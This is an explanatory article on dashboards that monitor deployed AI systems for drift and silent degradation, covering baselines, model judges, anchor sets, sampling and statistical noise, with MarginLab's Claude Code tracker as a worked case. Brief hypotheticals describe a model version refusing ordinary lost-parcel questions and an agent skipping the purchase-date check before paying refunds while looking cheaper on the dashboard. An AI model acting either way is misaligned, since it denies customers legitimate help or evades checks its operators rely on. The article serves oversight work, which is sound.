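# Operator dashboards for AI system health: trend lines, traffic-light bands and early warning of drift

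## What an AI health dashboard is and why it is needed

An AI health dashboard is a screen that shows operators how well a deployed AI system is working. It displays a handful of indicators, which are numbers that software regularly computes from the running system, such as the error rate or the share of requests the system refuses. Each indicator usually appears as a line over days or weeks, with a colour for its latest value: green for normal, amber for suspect and red for unacceptable. Operators are responsible for keeping the system within its requirements, and they have some power to change, restrict or stop it.

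The system may be a model that makes predictions, such as which card payments are fraudulent, a language model that writes answers, or an agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine or a booking system. In each case, the operators want to notice that the system is getting worse early enough to act.

### From a logged request to a decision

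Take an online shop whose customer-service assistant, built on a language model, gets about 5% of its conversations wrong on an ordinary day. (The shop is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

The software first logs each conversation's text, the time, the model version and how many seconds the customer waited. The log doesn't show whether the answers were good, so the shop draws 1,000 conversations a day at random, and reviewers, or a second language model with a checklist, mark each one as passed or failed. On Monday 50 fail, so the indicator, the daily failure rate, is 5%.

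On its own, 5% could be excellent or terrible. It needs a baseline, the period or dataset that defines normal behaviour, and the shop uses its first eight weeks after launch, when the rate averaged 5%. The comparison can be as simple as a subtraction. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for catching degradation in medical AI, gives the rule as

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ

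where f is the model, D_t the cases from period t for which the right answer is known, m a performance measure such as accuracy, D_val the validation data that serve as the baseline, and δ a tolerance that somebody chose beforehand. With a baseline accuracy of 95% and a tolerance of two points, the shop's rule fires when accuracy drops below 93%, in other words when the failure rate passes 7%. Where nobody knows the right answers, the same review falls back on comparing the model's recent outputs with its earlier ones, and it counts a shift when the distance between the two distributions exceeds a set value.

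The daily values form a trend line. Suppose that from Monday to Sunday they are 5.0, 5.4, 5.1, 5.9, 6.3, 6.8 and 7.4%. Only Sunday's value breaks the rule, but anyone who sees the whole week will suspect a climb from Thursday on, even though some of the variation is due to chance in which conversations the shop sampled. The shop colours values up to 7% green, 7 to 10% amber and anything higher red, because it has promised its management that no more than 10% of conversations will go wrong. Each coloured range is called a band. Breaking that promise would be a failure of the *system*, as distinct from the failure of a single conversation.

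On Sunday the line enters the amber band, and the software sends the operator on duty an alert. If the trouble began on Thursday, the detection delay was three days. If the rate will pass 10% on the following Friday, the operator has a lead time of five days. Nothing so far has improved the assistant. The operator can now wait, read the failed conversations, go back to last week's prompt (the standing instructions that the shop gives the model), send some kinds of question to human staff, or switch the assistant off.

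What a dashboard reveals depends a lot on early choices, such as which baseline to use. If the shop had compared each week only with the week before, it would have seen a rise of just half a point each time, and the failure rate would have doubled in ten weeks without any single comparison looking alarming. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. They divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. In the practice they reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, and people choose the metrics, look at the dashboards and work out what went wrong.

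### Why uptime monitoring is not enough

Software teams used dashboards long before they ran AI systems. The usual indicators are availability, response time, throughput and the rate of error messages. These catch many failures in ordinary software, because a broken program tends to crash, stall or return an error. An AI system can fail without doing any of these. The shop's assistant can answer every request within two seconds and without error messages, keeping the uptime dashboard green, while it gives a quarter of its customers the wrong deadline for returns.

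Silent degradation occurs when an AI service stays up but its answers get worse. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One participant said that a filter in the team's data processing had been discarding a quarter of the data for a few months before the team noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build their own models, have also published accounts of quality drops that their monitoring missed.

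Uptime indicators sometimes catch such faults by accident. Another participant investigated a fall in a model's throughput and found that one of its inputs had been arriving empty. That fault showed up because it slowed the system down, which a wrong return deadline would not do.

Teams often can't observe the quality of an AI system's output at the time. A lender learns whether a borrower defaults months or years after the model approved the loan. A customer who was given the wrong deadline may never complain. Teams therefore rely on proxy indicators, which stand in for quality when the true outcome is unknown or late, or on coworkers who report problems. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and explained that the team got a message whenever somebody in the company saw an odd output.

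### What drifts

Drift is a sustained departure of inputs, outputs or performance from the baseline, whether or not it does harm. Degradation is drift that lowers the quality or safety of what the system does. Operators care about degradation, but without correct answers to compare outputs against, a monitor mostly detects drift.

In *data drift* the inputs change. A strike hits the shop's delivery firm, and questions about lost parcels, which the assistant handles badly, go from a tenth of the traffic to nearly a third. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, call this feature drift and write it as P(X_old) ≠ P(X_new): the probability distribution of the inputs X is no longer what it was. (The vocabulary is not settled. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, give "covariate drift" as another name for the same thing.)

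In *concept drift*, the correct answer to a given input changes. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, customers still ask the same question in the same words, but the old answer is now wrong. In symbols, P(Y | X), the distribution of correct answers Y given the input X, changes, while P(X), the distribution of inputs, may stay the same.

Somebody can also change the system while the world stays the same. A developer might edit the prompt, an engineer might add a server with different settings, or the supplier might release a new model version under the same product name. The new version might then refuse to discuss compensation for lost parcels.

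A little arithmetic shows why an operator needs to tell these apart. The overall failure rate is the sum, over the kinds of question, of each kind's share of the traffic multiplied by its own failure rate. Say the shop has only two kinds:

| | Routine questions: share, failure rate | Lost parcels: share, failure rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90%, 3% | 10%, 23% | 5% |
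| Data drift (the strike) | 70%, 3% | 30%, 23% | 9% |
| Concept drift (the new return period) | 90%, 7.5% | 10%, 23% | 9% |
| New model version | 90%, 3% | 10%, 63% | 9% |

The trend line climbs from 5% to 9% in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. During the strike, the shop might pass parcel questions to staff. After the policy change, it has to update the documents the assistant answers from. After the model change, it should go back to the old version if the supplier still offers it. To tell the cases apart, the operator has to look at slices (parts of the traffic taken separately) and at a record of who changed what and when.

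Leest and colleagues describe a similar problem for a website that predicts which customers are about to leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly fall and set off a drift alert, but the alert doesn't show the cause. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should do nothing. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format upstream, in which case the model is getting bad input and the data pipeline needs repair.

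Concept drift usually lowers performance, whereas shifts in inputs or predictions may be harmless. It is hard to detect because it involves the correct answers, which the monitor mostly lacks. It is also the property that teams monitor least; Naveed and colleagues found it in two of their 94 sources.

### Where the display comes from

Little on an AI health dashboard is new. The trend line with limits goes back to Walter Shewhart, who worked on the quality of telephone equipment at Western Electric and Bell Telephone Laboratories. In 1924 he sketched the first control chart, which plotted measurements from a production line over time between control limits computed from the process's normal variation. Engineers would investigate points outside the limits and treat the rest as ordinary scatter.

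The coloured lights and alarms owe much to the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants, where a few people oversee machinery they cannot see. Lenders were checking statistical models for drift long before anyone called it that. Because defaults take a long time to show, lenders compare today's loan applicants with the people whose records were used to build the credit score, and they commonly summarise the difference in one number, the population stability index. Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services, contributed the explicit target (for example, that 99.9% of requests succeed) and an on-call engineer responsible for meeting it.

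Credit scoring is the closest of these precedents, since it also deals with a model whose mistakes come to light late. Measurement was easier in Shewhart's factory, where an inspector could put a gauge on the part. The shop's failure rate depends on a grader's opinion of a conversation, and the grader can drift too.

### How far the practice is documented

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took stock in March 2026 with a report numbered NIST AI 800-4. In it Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. Applied to the shop, they come out roughly like this:

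| Category | Guiding question, in brief | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Is the failure rate still near 5%? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do answers arrive within two seconds? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Do customers understand and use the answers? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can a user talk it into handing out discount codes? |
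| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does it handle personal data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do many customers lose refunds that the shop owed them? |

Uptime monitoring covers the second row, and silent degradation belongs mainly in the first.

The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report's stated total is more than 250 participants, but these counts add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and chat logs.

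Rao and colleagues catalogued problems as practitioners see them and did not test any monitoring method. Under functionality, they list setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap and detecting drift as a barrier. A dashboard with coloured bands depends on all of these. Participants also complained that they had no standards to measure their monitoring against and that they had to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases.

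Monitoring in everyday practice looks basic. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups and rated four as early in maturity and one as advanced. The early teams worked mostly by hand and rarely acted on the basic tracking they did. Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or ones they had built themselves. Seven groups from six organisations are too few to support percentages, but the survey suggests that they were not unusual.

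The most useful count of the evidence on whether these tools work comes from a review by Naveed and colleagues. It covers 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are "gray" literature such as preprints and vendors' websites. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The evidence is even weaker for generative AI, since 33 of the 50 sources that cover it are tool websites. One vendor, Coralogix, claims more than 4,000 teams as users, which is evidence of sales but doesn't show how often the product catches a real fault.

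Two features of the review's method affect how much can be concluded from the 45. First, 42 of them are gray literature, and vendors' websites are an unlikely place to find evaluations, so a review that left out gray literature would have produced a more favorable ratio. Second, the review excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that had no evidence of real deployment, even if researchers had tested them on benchmarks or in simulation. The count therefore omits much of the academic work on detecting drift.

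## What the dashboard measures

An AI system can be measured at five layers: the data going in, the answers coming out, the steps an agent takes in between, the servers it runs on, and the effects on customers and finances. Faults spread from one layer to another. If the shop's order database stops updating on Monday night, the assistant gives wrong answers about parcels on Tuesday, customers write in again on Wednesday, and the extra refunds appear in the accounts at the end of the month. Few monitoring setups could trace that fault all the way. Naveed and colleagues sorted their 94 sources by these layers and found that none covered all five and only eight covered four.

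Suppose the shop now lets its assistant look up orders and issue refunds, which makes it an agent. Its operators could choose from indicators like these:

| Layer | Indicator | Computed from | Available | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Share of missing or malformed fields | Format checks on each record | At once | Wrong values in the right format |
| | Age of the newest record | Timestamps | At once | Fresh records with errors in them |
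| | Distance from the baseline's mix of inputs | Current and baseline distributions, compared by a measure such as the population stability index | Hours to a day | Changes in the correct answer |
| Model outputs | Refusal rate | Phrase matching or a classifier | At once | Whether the refusal was right |
| | Answer length | Word counts | At once | Factual errors |
| | Score from a second model | That model's verdicts on a sample | Minutes to hours | Errors both models make |
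| Agent behaviour | Tool-call error rate | Log of the agent's steps | At once | Successful calls with the wrong order number |
| | Retries and steps per task | The same log | When the task ends | Whether the steps were the right ones |
| | Cost per task | Text processed times price, plus tool fees | When the task ends | Cheap failures |
| Servers | Response time | Request logs | Seconds | Fast wrong answers |
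| | Error rate | Status codes | Seconds | Wrong answers in a valid response |
| | Processor and memory use | Machine counters | Seconds | Everything about content |
| Users and business | Thumbs-down rate | Clicks | Minutes to days | Customers who never click |
| | Repeat contacts within a week | Customer records | A week | Customers who give up |
| | Refunds and complaints | Accounts | Weeks to months | The cause |

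Ready-made products cover some of the measures an operator might want. DataRobot's *Monitoring*, the documentation for a platform that runs models, lists displays for response time, throughput, errors, drift, accuracy, fairness, and processor and memory use. Business measures are "custom metrics", which the customer must define or choose from a prepared set.

### Indicators for language models and agents

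The refusal rate is the share of requests that the system declines. If it rises from 2% to 4%, customers may have started asking for discount codes, which the assistant should refuse, or a new model version may have started declining questions about lost parcels. The rate is the same in both cases, so somebody has to read a few dozen refused requests to tell which happened. Counting refusals by matching phrases also misses polite evasions, where the assistant answers a slightly different question from the one asked.

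Answer length is even easier to measure. A sudden drop may mean a new limit is cutting answers off mid-sentence, and a sudden rise may mean the model has begun repeating the customer's question. Length can't show whether the model is giving the shop's old return period or its new one, because "30 days" and "14 days" are equally long.

An operator can learn more from retries when software checks each draft. At Netflix, a language model writes short explanations of why the service recommends a title, and a second model checks them, returning rejected drafts up to three times before dropping them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 75% of explanations eventually passed. The paper treats a lasting fall in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the writing model has got worse. I'm not sure that follows,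 because a stricter checker would produce the same fall.

An agent's software keeps a trace, a log of each step with the tool used, the inputs and the result. Naveed and colleagues list problems that checking only the final answer can miss: loops, needless tool calls, half-finished tasks, and correct answers reached through unsafe actions. Say a refund normally takes six steps. If the order lookup starts failing every other time, the agent retries until it works and the customer still gets the money, so the problem shows up only in the tool-call errors and the step count. A drop in the step count can be worse. An agent that stops checking the purchase date before it pays out will finish in five steps and look faster and cheaper on the dashboard.

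Cost per task reacts more strongly than the step count. At each step the model usually rereads everything so far. If every step adds t tokens (the word fragments that suppliers charge for), a task of n steps makes the model read

t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2

tokens. Six steps come to 21t and eleven steps to 66t, so the reading bill triples while the number of steps doesn't quite double. (Suppliers' discounts for text the model has already read soften this.) All the coverage of the agent layer in the review by Naveed and colleagues came from gray literature, so there is little research on how closely any of these numbers follows the quality of the work.

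The thumbs-down rate counts only customers who click, and few do. One participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected only unhappy people to answer automated surveys, if anyone did. If 5% of the shop's customers are annoyed and one in ten of those clicks, the rate is 0.5%. A redesign that makes the button easier to find could double that overnight, even if no more customers were annoyed. A customer who is happy to hear the old, longer return period may well click thumbs-up, even though that answer is out of date.

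### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The shop cannot directly measure within the hour whether customers got correct answers. Operators call an indicator *leading* if it moves before the harm shows and *lagging* if it moves afterwards. Refunds and complaints are lagging indicators. The mix of incoming questions can be a leading indicator, since it may change before anyone has had reason to complain, but it is a much less direct sign of whether the answers are correct.

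Practitioners call the true outcome of a case its label. A second model at the shop sorts card payments into legitimate and fraudulent. The label arrives when a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back, often weeks later. Suppose two payments in 1,000 eventually prove fraudulent and half of the disputes arrive within 30 days. Payments from 30 days ago will then show one fraud in 1,000, and yesterday's will show almost none. The trend line slopes down towards the present even if the fraud rate is steady. The shop can avoid this by comparing every week's payments at the same age, for example by counting only the frauds reported within 30 days of payment, but then the newest point is a month old.

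Some labels never arrive because the system prevents them. If the model blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent, so the shop finds out about the frauds it let through but hardly ever about the honest customers it turned away. It could learn more by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through and covering the losses from those that are fraudulent.

Naveed and colleagues found that 15 of the sources they reviewed described missing or late labels as a problem. Eight sources offered a remedy, mostly proxy indicators, but it is still unclear how far operators can trust those proxies.

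### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

For classifiers, which assign each case to one of a few classes, there is a way to estimate accuracy without any new labels. A classifier usually gives a probability with each prediction. It is *calibrated* if these probabilities match reality, so that of all the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, 90% turn out right. Confidence-based performance estimation takes the average:

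estimated accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts for case i. The reasoning is short. Count a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With a calibrated model, the expected value of case i is pᵢ, so the expected number of correct predictions is the sum of the pᵢ.

Here are four payments at the shop, with the model's confidence and the real chance that its prediction is right:

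| Payment | Prediction | Model's confidence | Real chance, at baseline | Real chance, after concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, regular customer | Legitimate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gift card, long-standing account | Legitimate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Five phones, new account | Fraud | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Large order, new address | Legitimate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

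The estimated accuracy is 80%, or 3.2 correct predictions out of four. Four cases are far too few for a dashboard. With 1,000 independent payments in the same proportions, the actual accuracy would typically differ from the estimate by about 1.2 percentage points by chance.

The method can handle data drift. If large orders to new addresses replace the small orders from regular customers, the average becomes (0.55 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.55)/4 = 0.70. The estimate falls by ten points before any disputes come in.

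Suppose instead that criminals start breaking into long-standing accounts and buying gift cards. The payments look the same to the model as before, so its confidence stays at 0.90, but only half of them are now legitimate. Real accuracy drops to 70% while the estimate stays at 80%. Adjusting the formula can't fix this, because the estimate depends only on the inputs and the model, and neither has changed. Poor calibration causes a different error. If a model is 95% confident but right only 85% of the time, the estimate will be ten points too high from the first day.

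A related method, average thresholded confidence, works better for models that are consistently overconfident. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) describes it as a simple way to use a classifier's class probabilities. The operator uses labelled data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimated accuracy. This method also fails to detect the gift-card fraud.

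Operators can instead label some cases and measure accuracy on those. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) compares label-free methods with this approach. Labelling more cases brings the measured accuracy closer to the true value but costs more. Operators can also combine labelling with label-free estimation. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a label-free estimate whose error may grow linearly with time. The method therefore computes the estimate's uncertainty and, once that passes a limit, requests human labels for the cases that contribute most to it.

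This approach works poorly for free text. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which are not the probability that a statement it writes, such as "the return period is 30 days", is true.

### When a second model marks the answers

For free text, many teams use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. The judge makes mistakes, and they go straight into the trend line. If r is the true failure rate, c the share of bad answers that the judge rejects and w the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects, the dashboard will show

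displayed failure rate = c · r + w · (1 − r)

If the assistant fails in 4% of conversations, and the judge rejects 80% of the bad answers and 2% of the good ones, the dashboard shows 3.2% + 1.9% = 5.1%, which is close enough to the true rate. If the judge's supplier then releases an update that makes the judge reject 5% of good answers, the dashboard shows 3.2% + 4.8% = 8.0%. That is well into the shop's amber band, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

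The remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of old answers that people score once and the current judge scores repeatedly. The answers and the human scores stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this on two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Li replayed them as streams of 1,200 items and replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300. The new judge gave slightly higher scores, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

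With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five live items, the method detected the swap in 60 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 live items, it detected the swap in only 7% of runs.

A harsher judge is a more dangerous case, because its lower marks look like a decline in the product. Li produced one by telling the original judge to choose the lower mark when in doubt. With this judge, both the product monitor and the anchor monitor could raise an alert. Li's rule attributed the change to the judge if the anchor alert came first or no more than 300 items after the product alert. The rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in all 120 on the summaries. (Li's abstract reports 240 of 240 for the summaries, but the results table has 120 runs.) These results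 are good, but they come from replayed data and don't show how well the method works in a live product.

An anchor set also misses some problems. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can lose agreement with people without changing itself, because the cases it scores change. If the shop starts selling furniture, the judge may misjudge every answer about assembly while still agreeing perfectly with the human scores on last year's anchors. And when the shop shortened its return period, the human scores on old answers about returns became wrong too. Finding these problems takes fresh human ratings of current traffic.

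Kong and colleagues collected such ratings at Netflix. Each week they drew about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newly added titles, and at least three people rated each one. The majority verdict counted as the truth. Kong and colleagues then scored the judge and every individual rater against it and required

judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

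on three measures: the share of bad explanations the judge rejected, the share of good ones it accepted, and the share of bad ones it rejected for the same reason as the people. During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge met the requirement every week, including on new titles.

This is more reassuring the more closely the raters agreed, but the paper gives neither their scores nor the judge's. If three raters catch 95, 90 and 85% of the bad explanations, the judge has to catch at least 80%. If they catch 95, 80 and 65%, it only has to catch 50%. Kong and colleagues defend this variable threshold by arguing that a judge shouldn't be penalised for cases that people also find hard. That is a fair way to grade the judge, but it doesn't help a Netflix member who reads a misleading explanation. The paper's 98.6% agreement figure is for a different model, which had the easier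 job of comparing the judge's reasons with the raters'.

The weekly reviews also found faults that didn't show up in the agreement scores. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every criterion and still read oddly. The judge and the raters worked from the same guidelines, so they could agree perfectly about an explanation that the guidelines didn't cover.

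Absolute numbers have to come from offline tests. *DART* (2026) compared a judge with two human annotators on 200 cases of what it calls harm drift. The judge agreed with the human consensus in 82.5% of cases and missed about a fifth of the cases the humans flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 between the judge and the humans and 0.72 between the two humans. Judges of this kind seem good enough to watch for large changes in a failure rate, but I would be wary of relying on them to detect a one-point change.

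### What sampling and privacy rules keep out of sight

Reviewers and judges usually score only a sample of conversations, and at ordinary sample sizes they miss most rare failures. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's address in one conversation in 10,000. The chance that the shop's daily sample of 1,000 includes such a conversation is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 10%, so reviewers will see the first one after about ten days on average. If the shop has 50,000 conversations a day, the assistant will have revealed roughly 50 addresses by then.

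Operators can sample more heavily where they expect trouble, as Netflix did with new titles, but then they have to correct the overall failure rate. Say the shop draws half its sample from lost-parcel questions, though they make up only 10% of traffic, and half from routine ones. At the baseline failure rates of 23% and 3%, the sample's raw failure rate is 13%. Weighting each slice by its share of traffic gives the true rate of 5%. Naveed and colleagues also recommend checking a sample of the cases that no monitor flagged, since otherwise nobody learns what the proxies miss.

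Privacy rules limit what anyone may look at. Rao and colleagues quote Pratt and Tanjaya's warning that activity logs may contain personal data which a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names only partly solves the problem, because timestamps and details of an agent's actions can still identify its user. Summaries of many conversations protect people better, but they omit the detail an operator needs to work out what went wrong.

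Privacy limits restrict what some indicators can measure. If the shop masks order numbers before the judge reads a conversation, the judge can't check whether the assistant quoted the right delivery date. If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, a complaint on day 45 can't be matched to its conversation, and the label is lost. Breaking results down by age or ethnicity requires data that the shop may have no right to collect. Sending conversations to an outside monitoring service can also breach a company's own privacy policy.

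Existing tools mostly use access rights and audit trails to control who can see data after it is collected. Naveed and colleagues list as unsolved the harder tasks of recording prompts and answers in a way that protects privacy and detecting drift without exposing individual records. An anchor set raises the same privacy problem because it works only if the shop keeps the same conversations for years. The shop could write artificial conversations instead, provided they resemble what its customers ask.

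## How a trend line is computed and how much of it is noise

The shop's trend line would fluctuate even if its assistant never changed, because a different 1,000 conversations from the same day would give a slightly different rate. An operator who knows how large these fluctuations usually are can tell which rises deserve attention.

### The standard error of a rate

Count a failed conversation as 1 and a good one as 0. If each fails independently with probability p, the variance of a single count is p(1 − p). Averaging n of them divides the variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of the rate:

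standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At the shop's baseline, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of ordinary days should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the baseline, between 3.65% and 6.35%.

In the shop's bad week, each value up to and including Friday's 6.3% could be chance when considered on its own. Saturday's 6.8% is 2.6 standard errors above the baseline, and Sunday's 7.4% is 3.5 above it. The shop would have to review four times as many conversations to halve the noise, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number reviewed.

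*Confidence intervals around proportions* (2020) argues that many dashboards would be better with an interval drawn around each rate, because readers over-interpret noisy trends in small samples. It acknowledges that comparing two intervals by eye is a conservative test for a difference. For two equally noisy rates, the 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 3.9 times the standard error of either rate, but a proper test of the difference is already significant at 2.8 times.

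### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the large AI developers, publishes a trend line for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Every day it gives the agent 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and records the share the agent solves. The set has 731 public problems, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that the company built the tracker after Anthropic reported in September 2025 on faults that had lowered its models' quality. The tracker also displays running time, tool calls, tokens and cost.

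In late January 2026 the tracker reportedly had a baseline of 58% and these two results:

| Period | Runs | Pass rate | Drop | 1.96 standard errors | MarginLab's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 50% | 8 points | 13.7 points | Not significant |
| 30 days | 655 | 54% | 4 points | 3.8 points | Significant |

The smaller drop is the stronger evidence, because it comes from 13 times as many runs. But it only just clears the line, and only if the baseline of 58% is exact. A commenter in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces, objected that MarginLab seemed to count the uncertainty of only one of the two rates. The standard error of a difference includes both:

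√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the drop would have to reach 5.4 points to be statistically significant. A drop of exactly four points would be significant only if the baseline had roughly 6,000 runs. That many runs would take four months of testing, and the model under test, Claude Opus 4.5, had been out for about two months.

That objection may not hold, because the formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Suppose MarginLab uses the same 50 tasks every day, and the agent always solves 20 of them, never solves 12 and solves the other 18 half the time. The pass rate still averages 58%, but only those 18 tasks contribute noise, so 1.96 standard errors shrink from 13.7 points to 8.3 for one day and from 5.4 to 3.3 for the monthly comparison. The four-point drop would then be significant. A shared cause, such as an overloaded server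 that slows all of a day's runs, makes the daily rates scatter more than the formula predicts. The safest estimate of the noise is therefore the standard deviation of the daily rates over a sufficiently long period when nobody changed anything.

The tracker's published thresholds don't quite fit the formula either. The discussion on frontpage gives ±14.0 points for a day, although the formula gives at most ±13.9 for 50 runs, whatever the baseline. For the later model Opus 4.6, *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives ±13.8 points for 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. The first agrees with the formula, but the formula gives about ±5.2 and ±2.6 for the other two. If MarginLab uses the narrower thresholds, it will flag a change in about 7 or 8% of comparisons where nothing has changed, rather than the intended 5%.

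Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, proposed in the same discussion that MarginLab run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. By the simple formula, that would lower the daily threshold to between 2.5 and 1.8 points but require 30 to 60 times as many runs. Press counted overloaded servers among the random causes that more runs would average out. Other commenters replied that the tracker should show failures caused by overloaded servers, because they affect users too. A team checking whether the supplier swapped the model should average over periods of overload, but those periods should stay visible if the team wants to know whether its service is good.

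### Fixed and rolling baselines

The shop's eight-week baseline is fixed, and with 56,000 reviewed conversations its standard error is below 0.1 points, but it becomes less representative as it ages. Those eight weeks may not include a Christmas rush, and in two years the shop may sell different products to different customers. Many teams therefore use a rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous 28 days, which adjusts to such changes automatically.

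A rolling baseline also follows degradation. Suppose the failure rate climbs by d points a day. The average of the previous W days lies (W + 1)/2 days in the past, so today's value exceeds the rolling baseline by

gap = d · (W + 1)/2

The gap stays the same however long the climb lasts. At half a point a week and W = 28, it is about one point. The shop's rule fires at two points above the baseline, so it would never fire with a rolling baseline, but would fire after four weeks with the fixed one. By the same formula, the fastest climb that a two-point rule would miss with a 28-day rolling baseline is nearly one point a week.

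Sudden changes are easier to catch, but a rolling baseline soon absorbs them. If the strike at the delivery firm raises the failure rate from 5% to 9% and the rate stays there, the gap between the current rate and the baseline starts at four points and shrinks each day as more bad days enter the average. After two weeks the gap no longer exceeds two points, so the alert clears even though 9% of conversations are still going wrong.

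It helps to leave a gap between the baseline period and the present. If the shop compares today with the 28 days that ended four weeks ago, the same slow climb produces a difference of three points, which is enough to trigger the rule. The rule would still miss a very slow climb. A fixed baseline that someone resets deliberately, recording the date and the reason, gives better protection, though it depends on someone remembering to review it.

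The choice of period can also make a system look better or worse than it is. MarginLab's chart began on 8 January, more than a month after the release of Opus 4.5, and one commenter on frontpage wondered whether that day was an unusually high point. Another replied that MarginLab may have started testing then. If a team picks its baseline because the results were good, those results were probably partly luck, and the following weeks will look like a decline even if the system is stable.

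### Windows, weekly cycles and slices

A longer time window smooths the line but makes it slower to show real changes. Pooling seven days gives the shop 7,000 conversations and cuts the standard error from 0.69 points to 0.26. But if the daily rate jumps from 5% to 9%, the seven-day rate rises to only 5.6% on the first day and takes a full week to reach 9%.

A trend chart should show the number of cases next to the dates. For example, MarginLab's 655 runs "in 30 days" amount to 13 full days at 50 runs each. The newest point is often easy to misread because its data is incomplete. If reviewers have marked only 100 of today's conversations by nine in the morning, its standard error is 2.2 points. Amplifying, a site that charts how much code on GitHub comes from AI agents, leaves out the current week and month until they are complete and never fills gaps by interpolation. If an operator still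 wants to see today's partial result, a hollow point with a wide interval shows the uncertainty better than a solid line.

Many services also have a weekly rhythm. Suppose lost parcels make up 8% of the shop's questions on weekdays and 15% at weekends, when people are at home waiting for deliveries. With the baseline failure rates of 23% for parcel questions and 3% for routine ones, the overall rate is 4.6% on a normal weekday and 6.0% on a normal Saturday or Sunday. The average is still 5%. To remove the rhythm, the shop subtracts each weekday's usual departure from that average:

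corrected rate = today's rate − (usual rate for this weekday − overall baseline)

Saturday's 6.8% becomes 5.8%, and Friday's 6.3% becomes 6.7%. The week now looks like a more general rise that had peaked by Friday, rather than a steep climb into Sunday. A seven-day window also removes the weekly pattern, since it always contains one of each weekday, but it adds the delay described above. Several people discussing MarginLab suspected weekly or daily patterns in Claude Code, and one asked for weekends to be highlighted. A test that runs once a day can't reveal a difference between morning and afternoon.

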